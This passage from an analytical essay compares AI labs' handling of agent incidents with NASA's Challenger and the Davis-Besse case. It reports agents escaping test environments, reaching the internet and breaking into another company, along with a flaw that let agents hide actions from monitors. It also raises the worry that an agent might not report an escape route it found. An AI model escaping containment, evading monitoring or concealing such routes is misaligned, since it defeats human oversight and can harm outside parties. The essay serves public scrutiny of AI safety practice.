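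OpenAI did better than NASA in one important way, because it stopped after a failure that did little harm. NASA's managers never grounded the shuttle to fix the joint before *Challenger* was lost. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

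The same results are also a reason for concern. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI had promised to secure its research systems, and its own agents then found more ways out. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be routes that take some skill to exploit, and skilful agents are the ones people worry about. An agent that wanted to keep a way out would also have a reason not to report it. Nothing suggests this happened, but a test by agents can't easily rule it out.

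Outsiders also found problems. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had discovered earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so the public couldn't question the repairs beforehand. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because people outside the company had to judge the danger largely from what the company told them.

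One of the flaws shows that a correction can exist without reaching the people who need it. OpenAI's agents found a weakness in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let an attacker run code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version, so users kept running the faulty one for months. Users now have an updated version because OpenAI told the developers what it had found, the step that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC missed after Davis-Besse.

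The length of a pause is a poor measure of learning, so Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, though longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, is weak evidence that it learned more. Comparing one failure with the next is more useful. In July OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents had broken into another company. In September it seems to have stopped training on the day of the escape, which is a large improvement, although the second incident was also much smaller. But both times, a model that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet got onto it.
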